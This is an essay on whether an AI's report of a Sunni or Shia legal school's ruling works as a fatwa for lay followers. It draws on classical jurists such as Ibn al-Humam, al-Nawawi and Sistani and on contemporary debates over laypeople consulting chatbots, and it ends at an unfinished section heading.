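# Does an AI's report of a legal school's ruling work as a fatwa for lay followers?

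## Fatwas, legal schools and following a scholar's ruling

A fatwa is a non-binding answer by a qualified jurist, a mufti, to a question of Islamic law. Modern fatwas mostly deal with ritual and everyday life, such as prayer on a journey, interest on a loan or the division of an estate. The questioner is usually a lay believer, with no legal training, who intends to follow the mufti's answer. People now ask language models such questions too, and *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) reports that millions of people consult them about Islam.

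A model often answers by describing a school's position, as in "the Hanafi school holds that ...". Taken literally, this sentence states a fact about a tradition of scholarship, and a historian with no religious belief could write it. But a believer who follows the Hanafi school can act on it immediately. Whether the report then works as a fatwa depends on who may rule on a question in Islamic law, and on what people who cannot rule for themselves should do.

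### Jurists' law

Muslims distinguish the sharia, which they regard as God's infallible law, from fiqh, the jurists' fallible understanding of it. Fadel (2008), in *The True, the Good and the Reasonable*, likens fiqh to Roman law because scholars, not governments, developed most of it. The explicit texts of revelation settle few questions, so scholars had to work out the rest. In a textbook example, revelation forbids grape wine but does not address other alcoholic drinks, such as beer. A jurist therefore asks why wine is banned, concludes that the reason is its power to intoxicate, and extends the ban to beer. He cannot be certain that intoxication is the reason, so his conclusion is only probable, as is most of Islamic law.

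Each ruling places an act in one of five classes: obligatory, recommended, permissible, disliked or forbidden. A believer incurs blame for omitting an obligatory act or committing a forbidden one. A recommended act earns reward, but omitting it brings no blame. God is indifferent to permissible acts, and a believer does better to avoid disliked ones. The classes mainly concern God's judgment in the next life and only sometimes matter in court. Judges hardly ever hear questions about how to pray, for example, but believers still want the right answer.

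A mujtahid is a jurist able to derive rulings from the sources himself, a process called ijtihad. Sunni Islam, the larger of the religion's two main branches, came to base its law on the teachings of four mujtahids: Abu Hanifa, Malik ibn Anas, al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal. Later generations built these teachings into the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools (the Arabic for a school is *madhhab*), each with its own authorities and settled rulings. By the thirteenth century at the latest, according to Fadel, legal specialists no longer interpreted revelation directly but followed the doctrine of earlier mujtahids. This changed the role of the mufti. Early theorists had assumed that every mufti was a mujtahid, but the thirteenth-century jurist al-Qarafi let an advanced student give opinions on matters he had memorised. In doing so, according to Islamic Law Blog's *Al-Qarāfī’s collection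 of legal distinctions* (2018), the student merely transmits the school's doctrine.

Al-Qarafi's *The Criterion for Distinguishing Legal Opinions from Judicial Rulings* mainly concludes that a judge's verdict was final and a mufti's legal opinion, or fatwa, was advisory, according to Zaytuna Bookstore's page on Fadel's translation. A judge investigates the facts and hears two parties, while a mufti works from what one questioner has told him. The mufti's answer covers every case that fits the description, and an unsatisfied questioner may generally ask a second mufti. No court enforces a fatwa on prayer, so it takes effect when the questioner decides to follow it.

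### Taqlid and its critics

Taqlid means acting on the ruling of a qualified authority without examining the evidence for it. The traditional Sunni position is that taqlid is obligatory for anyone who is not a mujtahid. Defenders of this position cite a Quranic instruction to ask those who know, and a story about the Prophet Muhammad. In the story, a companion with a head wound asked the men around him whether he could purify himself for prayer without water. They said no, so he washed the wound and died. Muhammad condemned the men who had answered and said that the only remedy for not knowing is to ask. The story supports a duty to ask, but also places a heavy responsibility on whoever answers.

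In Twelver Shia Islam, the largest Shia branch, a lay believer must follow a marja', a living senior jurist. The World Federation, a Twelver body, justifies this by the division of labour, since nobody can be an expert in every area of life. *Discourse Fifteen*, a Shia text on ijtihad and taqlid, adds that nobody may begin by following a dead authority, and that followers must turn to a living one when theirs dies. A Twelver who hears only what "the school" holds therefore still needs to know what his own marja' has ruled, whereas a Sunni can follow a school whose founder died in the eighth century. The Akhbaris, a minority current among the Twelvers, reject this arrangement and allow taqlid only of the twelve Imams, the line of leaders from the Prophet's family.

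Salafis, who want Muslims to return directly to the Quran and the Prophet's example, object to taqlid of the four schools, and some of their scholars have called it a form of idolatry. Al 'Alwani makes a narrower complaint in *Taqlid and Ijtihad*, where he is scathing about the ignorant follower who knows only that "a certain respected imam said this or did that" and cannot tell whether the imam was right. A language model that only reports a school's ruling leaves its reader in the same position.

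Part of the dispute over taqlid is about terminology, because Sunni writers have often kept the word for unjustified imitation and used other terms for a layperson's reliance on a mujtahid. According to al 'Alwani in *The Scope of Taqlid*, it is generally agreed that a Muslim may not take fundamental beliefs, such as the existence of God, on another person's authority. The dispute therefore concerns particular practical rulings. A Sunni who accepts taqlid in these matters need not think himself bound to one school for everything, since the doctrine of *takhayyur* permits him to take another school's ruling where it is more convenient. Modern legislators have used this doctrine to reform family law.

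### Combining two prayers because of rain

Each of the five daily prayers has a set time, but on a wet evening a congregation may want to pray the sunset and night prayers together to avoid a second trip to the mosque. The four schools disagree about whether it may do so, and about whether it may also combine the noon and afternoon prayers. IslamOnline summarises three of the positions from *Fiqh us-Sunnah*, a well-known manual by Sayyid Sabiq. A fatwa from An-Najah National University (2020) in Nablus gives the Hanafi position, in the case of a worshipper who arrives for the sunset prayer and finds the congregation already on the night prayer.

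| School | Noon and afternoon | Sunset and night | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | No | No | Only pilgrims on the hajj may combine, at Arafat and Muzdalifa |
| Maliki | No | Yes | In the mosque, at the time of the sunset prayer; actual or expected rain, or mud and darkness on the way |
| Shafi'i | Yes | Yes | At the time of the earlier prayer; rain must be falling as each of the two begins |
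| Hanbali | No | Yes | At the time of either prayer; for people who come some distance to pray in congregation; snow, ice, mud and severe cold also count |

The reports differ in some details. IslamOnline reports that Malik *disliked* combining the noon and afternoon prayers for rain, while Islamweb's *Combining the Jumu‘ah and ‘Asr prayers due to rain* gives the Maliki ruling as impermissible, a different class of ruling. A second fatwa from An-Najah National University, issued in July 2020, mentions that some Hanafi scholars side with the Shafi'is. "The Hanafi school holds" normally refers to the school's relied-upon opinion, not to a view that every Hanafi shares. A school may have several recorded opinions, and the relied-upon one is the one its jurists have settled on for practice and fatwa. Finding that opinion requires knowing which books to trust. For the Hanafi prohibition, An-Najah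 National University cites the gloss of Ibn Abidin, a standard late manual of the school.

Fadel describes two views that medieval theologians held about such disputes. The fallibilists held that every question has one right answer, which is God's. A mujtahid who misses it in good faith is blameless and still earns a reward, though a smaller one than if he had found it. The infallibilists held that where revelation leaves a matter open, every sincere and diligent judgment by a qualified person is correct. Al-Ghazali, who argued for this view, compared jurists weighing ambiguous evidence to magnets, which attract only some materials, because a jurist's temperament and experience determine which arguments persuade him. Neither view gives a neutral observer a way to pick the true ruling on rain, since the fallibilists thought nobody could be certain of having it and the infallibilists thought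 there were several.

### Two ways for a model to answer

Suppose a user writes that it is raining hard and asks whether he can combine the sunset and night prayers. A model can answer directly that he may combine them when the rain makes it a hardship to reach the mosque. Or it can give a school-relative answer, that the Shafi'i, Maliki and Hanbali schools allow this under certain conditions and the Hanafi school does not. If the user has mentioned that he is a Hanafi, the model may give only the Hanafi ruling.

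Human fatwa bodies both give outright rulings and report the schools' positions. *Combining two Prayers because of Rain* (2010), from Jordan's General Iftaa' Department, gives an outright ruling. The department calls combining a concession of Islamic law that most scholars accept, and requires that the worshippers intend to combine, that rain is falling at the start of both prayers, that it is heavy enough to wet their clothes, and that they pray in congregation at the mosque. It names no school that disagrees. Its condition about when the rain falls matches the Shafi'i rule, but the Maliki school accepts expected rain, and a Maliki congregation would not learn from the answer that it had more latitude. An-Najah National University listed the schools' positions, then told the latecomer to join with the intention of praying the sunset prayer, stay seated after its third unit, and wait for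 the imam to finish. A mufti can evidently report the schools' positions and give a fatwa in the same answer.

When a model states a ruling outright, without naming a school, the developer's problem is that it picks a school without telling the user. Abdelaal and colleagues test for this with 800 multiple-choice questions that ask for the ruling on a topic without naming a school. All four options are correct, one for each school, so a model with no leaning would choose each school about a quarter of the time. They warn that a Maliki who uses a model that leans towards the Hanbali school may adopt rulings that his own tradition does not endorse. Another 820 questions name a school, so each has a single right answer that can be checked in a good reference book. For example, asked for the Shafi'i position on performing the five prayers in congregation, a model should choose "communal obligation",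 a duty that some members of the community can discharge for the rest. The Maliki answer would be "recommended" and the Hanbali one "individual obligation".

Some developers have built the relative form into their products. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that was accessed more than 1.9 million times in less than a year. When an inheritance case depends on a disputed point, the system's calculator returns alternative divisions of the estate, for instance one by Hanafi law and one by the majority opinion.

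Honesty is another reason for a developer to have its model report a school's ruling rather than answer "yes, you may", which appears to vouch for a claim about God's law. Anthropic says in its published guidance for its Claude models that Claude deceives nobody when it answers accurately within a framework that is clear from context, such as when it explains what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot. The same reasoning seems to cover a report of Hanafi law. Anthropic adds that Claude should be careful where such an answer could do harm, as with alternative medicine.

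Some benchmarks may favour a direct ruling over a report of what a school holds. *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark for Arabic financial and sharia-compliant reasoning, uses a language model to grade each answer out of ten against one reference fatwa, with a point for directness and for phrasing suitable for a fatwa. An answer that lists the views of four schools would probably score lower than one that simply gives a ruling, so training a model to score well would push it towards answering like a mufti.

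### Status, permission and effect

Whether a school-relative answer "works as a fatwa" involves three questions, about status, permission and effect. The first is whether the answer is a fatwa by definition, given that a fatwa has to come from a qualified jurist. The second is whether the follower may act on the answer, whether or not it counts as a fatwa. Muftis have begun to address both questions for AI, and Egypt's state fatwa body, Dar al-Ifta, has ruled against AI fatwas. The third, which has to be settled by observation, is whether people treat the answer as a fatwa by doing what it describes and asking nobody else. The three questions can have different answers. An accurate sentence about the Hanafi rule on rain might not meet the definition of a fatwa but still be something a Hanafi may act on, while a garbled version that nobody should act on can still lead him to pray the night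 prayer before its time.

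## Reporting a ruling and giving a fatwa in Sunni legal theory

Whether an answer is a fatwa by definition depends on what a mufti does that a mere reporter does not. The two roles overlap, because Muslim jurists treat giving a fatwa as a kind of informing. The Saudi jurist Saad al-Shathri (الشثري), in a short paper on the mufti and the questioner, defines a mufti as someone who informs people of God's ruling without binding them to it. Al-Nawawi's *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i text, reports the view of his predecessor Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245) that a mufti resembles a narrator of hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. A mufti may give a fatwa to his own relative, just as a narrator may narrate a hadith to his, whereas a witness may not testify for a relative.

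On this view, the classical distinction between a fatwa and a report depends on whose conclusion the questioner hears. A mufti who says "you may combine the prayers" is also reporting a conclusion about God's law, but it is his own, while someone who says "the Shafi'i school permits it" is reporting other people's conclusion.

### Ibn al-Humam's argument

The Hanafi jurist Ibn al-Humam (d. 1457) distinguished reporting a ruling from giving a fatwa in his commentary on the *Hidaya*, a standard textbook of the school. Ibn Abidin (d. 1836) repeated the distinction in the introduction to his gloss, the same manual that An-Najah National University cites on combining prayers. Brooks's *Some Protocols of Fatwa in Light of Classical Scholarship* gives the Arabic with a translation.

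Ibn al-Humam writes that legal theorists have settled on the view that the mufti is the mujtahid, so a person who has only memorised a mujtahid's opinions is not a mufti. When asked for a ruling, such a person must state the opinion of a mujtahid, such as Abu Hanifa, as a report (*hikaya*). Ibn al-Humam concludes that his own contemporaries give transmission (*naql*) of a mufti's words for the questioner to act on, not fatwa.

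Brooks adds in brackets that non-mujtahids are not muftis "in the real sense", which suggests that they are still muftis of a lesser sort. The Arabic says only that such a person is not a mufti. Other Hanafis wrote in similar terms. *The Principles of Iftā and its Etiquettes* is a modern manual for muftis by the Pakistani Hanafi jurist Taqi ‘Uthmānī (usually spelled Usmani in English), and its English edition adds notes from other scholars. One note quotes Ibn al-Shihna's claim of a consensus that a mufti must be capable of ijtihad. Another cites al-Bazzazi's rule that a non-mujtahid may give a fatwa only by relating what he knows of the jurists' opinions.

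A reporter does not become a mufti by adding the school's arguments to its ruling. Abu Hanifa reportedly forbade anyone to give a fatwa based on his view without knowing where he had taken it from. Ibn Abidin thought this prohibition was meant for mujtahids. He explained that knowing an argument here means knowing that no other evidence contradicts it, which only a mujtahid can check. He saw no benefit in merely knowing which text Abu Hanifa had drawn a ruling from.

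The end of Ibn al-Humam's passage matters most for school-relative answers. In the Arabic, the transmitter repeats the mufti's words *so that* the questioner may adopt them. Ibn al-Humam reclassified his contemporaries' answers without changing how they were used. He did not ask his contemporaries to stop answering, or expect laypeople to treat the answers as information about the history of Hanafi thought. A person who says "I was only reporting" has denied giving a fatwa in the strict sense, but not giving guidance. Whether a machine can be a transmitter is a separate question.

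### Chains of teachers and well-known books

Ibn al-Humam added that a transmitter must either have a chain of transmission back to the mujtahid whose opinion he reports or take the opinion from a well-known book in general use, such as those of Muhammad al-Shaybani, Abu Hanifa's student. He justified the use of books by analogy with hadith. Scholars accept a hadith as certain when so many people have passed it on that they cannot all have been lying or mistaken, and he thought an opinion in a famous book had comparable support.

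Hanafis graded their books accordingly. Six works by al-Shaybani form the core of the school because reliable chains of transmitters handed them down, as Calder explains in *İbn Abidin’in ‘Ukudü Resmi’l-Müfti” Adlı Risalesi*, the Turkish version of his study of a poem by Ibn Abidin on the mufti's task. Other works under al-Shaybani's name rank lower because their transmission is weaker. A further group of rulings comes from later jurists, who ruled on cases that Abu Hanifa and his students had left unanswered.

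A book's standing can change. Ibn al-Humam forbade fatwas from *al-Muhit al-Burhani*, a large Hanafi compendium, saying it mixed all sorts of opinions together. The Indian scholar Abd al-Hayy al-Lakhnawi repeated the warning in the nineteenth century, then read the book and found it careful. He decided that the real reason for the ban was that hardly anyone in Ibn al-Humam's time could find a copy. The book now has a modern edition in twenty-five volumes, and Usmani, who has read much of it, defends its arrangement.

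Al-Nawawi gives similar rules for Shafi'i books and matches the wording of the answer to the quality of the source. When a jurist finds an opinion only in a copy he has no reason to trust, he may give a fatwa on it if it agrees with the school's principles and he can derive such rulings himself. He should say that he found it attributed to al-Shafi'i, not "al-Shafi'i said". Someone who cannot derive such rulings may only mention what he found, for instance by saying "I found it in a copy of the book of so-and-so", and al-Nawawi specifies that this is not in the form of a fatwa.

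Shafi'i theory thus allows a speaker to report a ruling without offering it as a fatwa, but he must openly admit that he cannot vouch for its source. Saying only "the Shafi'i school holds" does not include this admission.

### The ranks of muftis

If only mujtahids can be muftis, a community may have no mufti. Al-Nawawi, following Ibn al-Salah, observed that there had been no independent mufti for a long time. He still called others muftis and sorted them by what they were able to do. The labels in the table are descriptive.

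| Mufti | Ability | Answers he may give |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Masters revelation, consensus and analogy, and follows no school | Any, by his own ijtihad |
| Adherent of the founder's method | Has the same mastery, but finds the founder's method the best | Any, by his own ijtihad |
| Mujtahid within the school | Masters the founder's principles, but often falls short in hadith or Arabic | The founder's rulings, and new ones derived from his principles |
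| Weigher of opinions | Knows the school and its proofs, but is weaker at deriving rulings | The school's rulings, with a preference among them, and some analogies |
| Transmitter | Knows the school's clear and difficult points, but is weak on proofs | Recorded rulings, and cases that are obviously the same or fall under a settled rule |

All five must know the school's law by heart and have an aptitude for legal thinking. The transmitter resembles the person whom Ibn al-Humam refused to call a mufti, yet al-Nawawi relies on both the transmitter's reports and his fatwas.

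Someone who has memorised a book or so of Shafi'i law but has none of these abilities falls below the ranks. A layperson must try to reach a proper mufti, even in another town. If he cannot, he may ask the memoriser, who may pass on the ruling as written if he finds exactly the same case in a trusted book. The memoriser may not reason from a similar case, even if he sees no difference between the two, because he could be mistaken.

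Shafi'is had earlier disagreed about whether someone who practises taqlid may give fatwas at all. Al-Qaffal al-Marwazi (d. 1026) allowed it for anyone who had memorised a founder's school and texts, even if he did not grasp the finer points. His student Abu Muhammad al-Juwayni required complete mastery. He compared someone who has only memorised the school to a layman who collects the fatwas of various muftis and answers questions from them.

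Ibn al-Salah tried to reconcile the two positions. He argued that those who forbade such fatwas meant only that the speaker must not present the answer as his own. The speaker should attribute it to the imam he follows, with a phrase such as "The madhhab of Al-Shāfiʿī is such-and-such". If people already know which school he answers from, he may leave the attribution out. Ibn al-Salah held that such speakers count among muftis because they stand in for them and do their work, though they are not truly muftis themselves.

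The phrase Ibn al-Salah prescribes is almost word for word the opening of a school-relative answer. He regarded it as the proper way for a non-mujtahid to do a mufti's job. A speaker who uses it is honest about where the ruling comes from, but may still be guiding people.

Ibn Daqiq al-Id (d. 1302) still called these answers fatwas. He argued that if only mujtahids could give fatwas, people would suffer great hardship or follow their own desires. He concluded that it is enough for a trustworthy person who understands the imam's words to relate them to the layperson. He cited as precedent the wives of Muhammad's companions, who followed what their husbands related from him about menstruation. According to Usmani, Ibn Daqiq al-Id also reported a consensus in his own day that this kind of fatwa was permissible.

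Much of the disagreement is about terminology, since Ibn al-Humam and Ibn al-Salah both want the non-mujtahid to attribute his answer and expect the questioner to act on it. The disagreement may be substantive for cases that the books do not mention. Al-Nawawi lets the reporter answer when a new case is plainly the same as a recorded one, while in Ibn al-Humam's passage the reporter's only duty is to state a mujtahid's opinion.

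### An age without mujtahids

Abu Muhammad's son, the better-known al-Juwayni (d. 1085), took up the problem in his *Ghiyathi*, which considers how Muslims should follow the law if the mujtahids die out and only transmitters of their schools remain. Al-Nawawi cites the book for al-Juwayni's view that when a mufti derives a new ruling from the founder's principles, the questioner practises taqlid of the founder, not of the mufti. Since al-Nawawi also accepts taqlid of the dead, a layperson can follow a mujtahid even when none is alive.

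Ibn al-Salah thought that whether a person who acts on a ruling later jurists derived from al-Shafi'i's principles is following al-Shafi'i depends on whether the ruling may be attributed to him. Shafi'is disagreed about this, and Ibn al-Salah thought the better view was that it may not. If the ruling is not al-Shafi'i's, it is hard to see how a person who acts on it is following him. This difficulty does not affect rulings that al-Shafi'i gave himself. But a sentence beginning "the Shafi'i school holds" may cover either kind, and a layperson cannot tell from the wording which he has received.

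Al-Juwayni expected the transmitters to be able to answer most questions, because he thought a case was unlikely to arise that the school had not settled directly, in substance or through a general rule. But he held that an expert in legal theory who knew how jurists derive rulings, and had not memorised much of a school's law, could not give fatwas based on his knowledge of theory. Such an expert had to ask someone else when he needed a ruling himself.

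In the nineteenth century, Ibn Abidin believed that no mujtahid muftis were left. He therefore held that jurists of his time had to follow the preferences of the school's earlier authorities, as if those men were still alive and giving them fatwas (quoted in Calder). Usmani likewise holds today that a mufti who practises taqlid transcribes his imam's fatwa and is not himself a mufti. Husain Kadodia, whose lectures supply many of the notes in the English edition of Usmani's manual, calls such a person a mufti in a metaphorical sense.

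### Why reporting takes training

Usmani holds that even a mufti who only transmits his school's rulings needs knowledge, astuteness and juristic ability, and that being able to read a law book is not enough. This is partly because the mufti has to apply the ruling to a person's case, allow for changing customs and deal with matters that the old books don't cover. He can also make a mistake earlier, when establishing what the school holds.

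Ibn Abidin complained that an error could pass through some twenty books as each author copied it from the one before. One of his examples concerns payment for religious services. Abu Hanifa and his two main students, Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani, did not allow hiring someone to perform an act of worship. Later Hanafis made an exception for teaching the Quran, because they feared that fewer people would learn it if teachers were unpaid, and others extended the exception to prayer leaders and to muezzins, who give the call to prayer. Then al-Haddad (d. 1397 or 1398) wrote that the school allowed payment for *reciting* the Quran. Many authors copied him, and some went on to allow payment for any form of worship. Ibn Abidin objected that the reason for the exception does not apply to recitation, since religion suffers no harm if nobody pays for it. Someone who reported al-Haddad's version could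 therefore cite many Hanafi books and still be wrong about the school's ruling.

Ibn al-Humam was also among the many Hanafis who repeated al-Bazzazi's mistaken claim that, in the Hanafi view, the repentance of a person who insults the Prophet cannot be accepted. Al-Bazzazi had based this claim on a book by Ibn Taymiyya, who was a Hanbali. Abu Yusuf and other early Hanafi authorities had written that the repentance is accepted.

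Such errors can be difficult to correct. Ibn Abidin once gave a fatwa on religious endowments that agreed with most of the reliable Hanafi books but contradicted *al-Durr al-Mukhtar*, a popular manual. A group of muftis wrote the manual's ruling next to his and declared they would accept nothing else. They had not seen a gloss on the manual that pointed out the mistake. Kadodia remarks that scholars now treat Ibn Abidin's own gloss with the same deference, and that few will admit it contains errors.

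Even an accurate sentence from a law book can mislead, because jurists often state a rule without its conditions when they have given them elsewhere or expect the reader to know them. A student who reads the books with a teacher learns these conditions, but someone who reads alone may not. When asked whether a self-taught reader of law books could give fatwas, the Shafi'i jurist Ibn Hajar al-Haytami replied that such a person was an ignorant layman who did not know what he was saying. He added that even a person with teachers may not give a fatwa from one or two books. Citing al-Nawawi, he said that ten would not be enough either, since ten or twenty sometimes all rely on one weak opinion.

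### The duty to give the relied-upon opinion

A transmitter who avoids these errors still has to find the school's relied-upon opinion. Abu Hanifa changed his mind on some questions, his students reported him differently, and they often disagreed with him. Ibn Abidin's poem therefore opens by saying that a mufti must give the opinion that competent authorities have preferred or, if they have not preferred another, the one in al-Shaybani's six core books. Brooks quotes Ibn Abidin as explaining that this duty applies equally to a person who wants to act on a ruling himself, and that not every scholar is competent to choose among the opinions.

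Where those authorities have expressed no preference, Ibn Abidin supplies an order of precedence:

- Abu Hanifa's opinion comes first, then Abu Yusuf's, then al-Shaybani's, and then those of two other students, Zufar and al-Hasan ibn Ziyad.
- Some subjects have their own rule. Abu Hanifa normally prevails on worship, Abu Yusuf on court procedure and al-Shaybani on inheritance.
- The school's concise textbooks outrank the commentaries on them, and the commentaries outrank collections of fatwas.
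- Set phrases show how strongly an author endorses an opinion. "The fatwa is given on this" counts for more than "this is sound".

Later authorities could override the ranking of jurists, and on seventeen points they preferred Zufar's view. A reporter who knows only that Abu Hanifa outranks Zufar would get all seventeen wrong.

The Maliki school has a comparable rule in favour of the *mashhur*, its dominant opinion. Brooks quotes al-Kharashi (d. 1690), an Egyptian Maliki, who reports that a non-mujtahid may rule only by the *mashhur*. Any other ruling is void because his appointment doesn't authorise it. Brooks applies this to muftis and often translates the Arabic as if it were about fatwas, but most of the passages concern judges, whose verdicts are binding, unlike fatwas. The quotations show how seriously Malikis took the dominant opinion, but are weaker evidence of what happens when a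 mufti ignores it.

For Shafi'is, al-Nawawi adds that a mufti may not answer only that there is a difference of opinion, or that the school has two views. The questioner wants something he can act on, so the mufti must give him the preferred opinion. If the mufti does not know which opinion that is, he should wait until he does or decline to answer. By this standard, an accurate report that only lists the four schools' positions on combining prayers in the rain would not be an adequate reply.

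### Is choosing an opinion still reporting?

These duties invite an objection to Ibn al-Humam, because a person who sorts through conflicting opinions, rejects false attributions and chooses one view seems to do more than repeat someone else's words. Ibn al-Salah's description of the mufti supports the objection. According to Calder, he wrote that the mufti stands to the texts of his school as its founder stood to the texts of revelation, and nobody would say the founder merely reported revelation.

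Ibn Abidin has a good reply for most cases. If competent authorities have already preferred one opinion, their preference is also a fact about the school, and the mufti can report it as he reports the opinions themselves. When he has to use the order of precedence, he applies a rule that other Hanafis can check. Calder describes the method as more or less automatic and doubts that muftis usually worked through all of it. In practice a mufti could find the answer in a standard textbook. The order of precedence mainly served to justify what the textbooks already contained.

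The reply does not cover cases where the books mark two conflicting opinions as sound. Ibn Abidin lists considerations that may decide between them, such as the majority's view, a clear benefit to an endowment, or which opinion suits the times better. A mufti cannot look up that last one. If none of the considerations helps, Ibn Abidin tells him to choose whichever opinion he likes. The mufti could remain a pure reporter by giving both opinions, but al-Nawawi would not count that as an answer. For these questions, a mufti has to choose between only reporting and telling the questioner what to do.

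A larger exception is when a mufti deliberately sets aside his own school's ruling. Usmani, in *Issuing a Fatwa on the Ruling of Another Madhhab*, says that a mufti who practises taqlid should by default answer only from his imam's school. He may borrow from another school if followers of his own face unbearable difficulty or a real need that has no other solution. The need must be severe and widespread, and he should preferably consult other scholars before acting on his own view of it. He must also check the borrowed ruling thoroughly, ideally with jurists of the other school, and adopt it with all its conditions. Reading one or two books is not enough here either, because each school has technical terms and stylistic habits that outsiders misread.

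Usmani gives the example of a woman whose husband has gone missing. In such cases, Hanafi jurists have given fatwas based on the Maliki ruling to spare her the hardship of their own school's rule. The decision to borrow rests on a judgment about need that could not have come from any Hanafi text. A woman who asks what "the Hanafi school holds" about her marriage could therefore receive an accurate report of the school's original doctrine and still not learn what a Hanafi mufti would tell her.

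## When a follower may act on a reported ruling, and whether a machine can be the reporter

Ibn al-Humam expected laypeople to act on rulings that a non-mujtahid had only transmitted. Whether a follower may act on a reported ruling depends on who transmitted it and why the follower should trust that person. Twelver Shia law has explicit rules about this. A lay Twelver must follow one jurist, whom he may never meet, so he usually learns that jurist's rulings secondhand.

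### Learning a marja's ruling in Twelver law

Ali al-Sistani, a marja' based in Najaf in Iraq, opens his manual of rulings with a chapter on taqlid. The English edition, *Islamic Laws*, lists four ways to obtain a mujtahid's fatwa:

- hearing it from the mujtahid himself;
- hearing it from two dutiful people, meaning people who fulfil their religious obligations and avoid what is unlawful;
- hearing it from one person whose word the follower trusts;
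- reading it in the mujtahid's own manual, provided the follower is confident that the manual is correct.

None of these reporters has to be a scholar, and the rule for a single reporter mentions only the follower's trust, not the reporter's character. Ibn al-Humam was stricter and required a chain of transmission or a well-known book. Sistani also lets followers rely on the manual until they are certain that the mujtahid has changed his mind. They have no duty to check, even if they think a change is probable.

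Sistani is stricter about what the report must contain. Where mujtahids differ on everyday matters, a layperson must follow the most learned of them if that mujtahid has given a fatwa. It also matters whether a precaution accompanies a ruling or replaces one. If a marja' rules that one wash in a large body of water purifies a ritually impure vessel, and adds that three washes would be a precaution, the extra washes are only recommended. If he gives no ruling and says only that, as a precaution, one must wash the vessel three times, his follower must either do so or follow the ruling of the next most learned mujtahid. A chatbot that summarised both statements as "wash it three times" would present a recommendation as a duty in the first case and omit a permitted alternative in the second.

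A chatbot would also need information on whether the marja' is alive and when the user began to follow him. Sistani agrees with *Discourse Fifteen* that a new follower must choose a living mujtahid, but he holds that existing followers must keep following the rulings of a marja' who has died if that marja' was more learned than the living candidates.

The chapter does not mention AI, but two of its four routes might extend to it. If a chatbot displays the relevant passage of a marja's manual, the follower is reading the manual and only needs to be confident that the text is genuine. If the chatbot answers in its own words, it resembles the single trusted reporter. Sistani presumably meant a human reporter, and his wording does not settle whether trust in a machine would be enough.

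In *ChatGPT and the Marjaʿ*, Takhshid (2025) compares routine AI answers to the manual. She points out that followers have long relied on intermediaries. They used to ask the imam of the local mosque and hope that he knew their marja's opinion, and later they telephoned the marja's office or searched his website. She thinks a language model works like these research tools for common questions, but she treats new questions separately because they require ijtihad.

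Senior Shia figures have said more about scholars' use of AI than about laypeople's. Takhshid cites a 2020 statement, made before ChatGPT, in which Ayatollah Makarem Shirazi wanted researchers to use new technology on Islamic sources, but rigorously, because Islamic law, unlike other fields, came to believers through the Prophet's family. Ayatollah Nouri Hamadani urged seminaries in 2024 to adopt AI promptly. In September 2026 the head of Iran's seminaries, Alireza Arafi, called for a "third way" between hasty enthusiasm and neglect, according to ABNA's *حوزه باید در برابر هوش مصنوعی راه سوم* (2026). He listed seven areas of use, including source texts, preaching and government, but did not list answering lay questions separately.

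The director of an association for legal theory at the Qom seminary came closest to addressing lay followers. Takhshid quotes him as saying in 2024 that, at first glance, one could argue that if AI has simply located the correct ruling, a person who follows it adheres to the sharia. He left open whether AI could ever qualify as a mujtahid. His argument helps a follower only if the ruling is correct, which a layperson cannot easily judge.

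### Whom a Sunni may ask

Sunni theorists make the questioner responsible for choosing the right person to ask. The Iraqi jurist Al-Zaidi (2025) collects their conditions in *Regulations for Issuing Fatwas Using Artificial Intelligence*. Al-Nawawi allowed people to consult anyone widely known to be fit to give fatwas, or anyone whose fitness a well-known scholar vouches for. Al-Ghazali held that a layperson may not accept a mufti's word without knowing that the mufti is learned. Al-Zarkashi, a fourteenth-century Shafi'i, added that the mufti must be known for uprightness as well as knowledge. Al-Zaidi applies the same test to fatwa websites, which a layperson may use only if they have an established reputation or recognised scholars endorse them.

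Two hadiths in the collection of Abu Dawud show why the choice matters. In one, a wounded man washed on his companions' advice and died (number 336). An article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo on the accuracy of AI fatwas applies the story to chatbots, which answer fluently and confidently without religious qualification. Muhammad said that the companions who gave the advice should have asked, so the story supports having a chatbot refer a question to a scholar when it lacks a reliable answer.

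In the other hadith (number 3657), Muhammad says that when someone receives a fatwa given without knowledge, the sin falls on whoever gave it. A second article, Prothom Alo's *যে ৫ কারণে এআই থেকে পাওয়া ‘মাসআলা’ গ্রহণ করা যাবে না*, uses this hadith to argue against accepting rulings from AI. A mufti can bear the sin because he is answerable to God for what he does, but a machine cannot.

Contemporary Sunni jurists disagree about whether laypeople may consult AI without a human mufti. The Saudi jurist al-Shehri distinguishes five positions on this in *أحكام استعمال الذكاء الاصطناعي في الفتوى والبحث الفقهي* (2025), a paper on using AI in fatwas and legal research.

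| Position | What a layperson may do | Some of its supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Nothing | Shawki Allam, a former mufti of Egypt |
| Permission with safeguards | Consult a system that scholars have built, tested and regularly reviewed | Omar al-Muhaimid |
| Permission for scholars only | Nothing | Khalid al-Mushayqih, al-Shehri |
| Permission for older technology | Choose among ready-made answers in a system with no recorded errors | Ajeel al-Nashmi |
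| Permission by type of question | Look up calculations and settled rulings | Mutlaq al-Jasser, Al-Zaidi |

Al-Zaidi allows lay people to use AI directly for calculations, such as alms or shares of an estate, and for fixed rulings that muftis have already given. The ruling must not vary with time, place or circumstances, and the answer must not require new reasoning or further questions to the user. Many school-relative answers about prayer would seem to qualify. But he concludes that people cannot yet rely fully on ChatGPT. When he tested it in August 2024, both the paid and free versions got an inheritance case wrong, giving shares to a dead man's full brother and sisters although his living father excluded them. Inheritance is one of the subjects he thinks suitable for AI, so his permission makes more sense for a dedicated calculator than for a general chatbot.

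Al-Shehri forbids laypeople to use even the inheritance calculators. He says from experience that users often enter heirs by their relation to the user instead of the deceased. A son may enter "a mother and two sisters" when his father left a wife and two daughters, and the calculator will give the wrong shares, whereas a human mufti could notice the mistake. This weakness is real, although a form that asked how each heir was related to *the deceased* would prevent much of it. Al-Shehri also objects to permission with safeguards, because several safeguards require the user to understand legal terms and know which facts matter. He thinks hardly anyone but a trained student could meet them, and that people would eventually forget the safeguards and remember only the permission.

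### A narrator without uprightness

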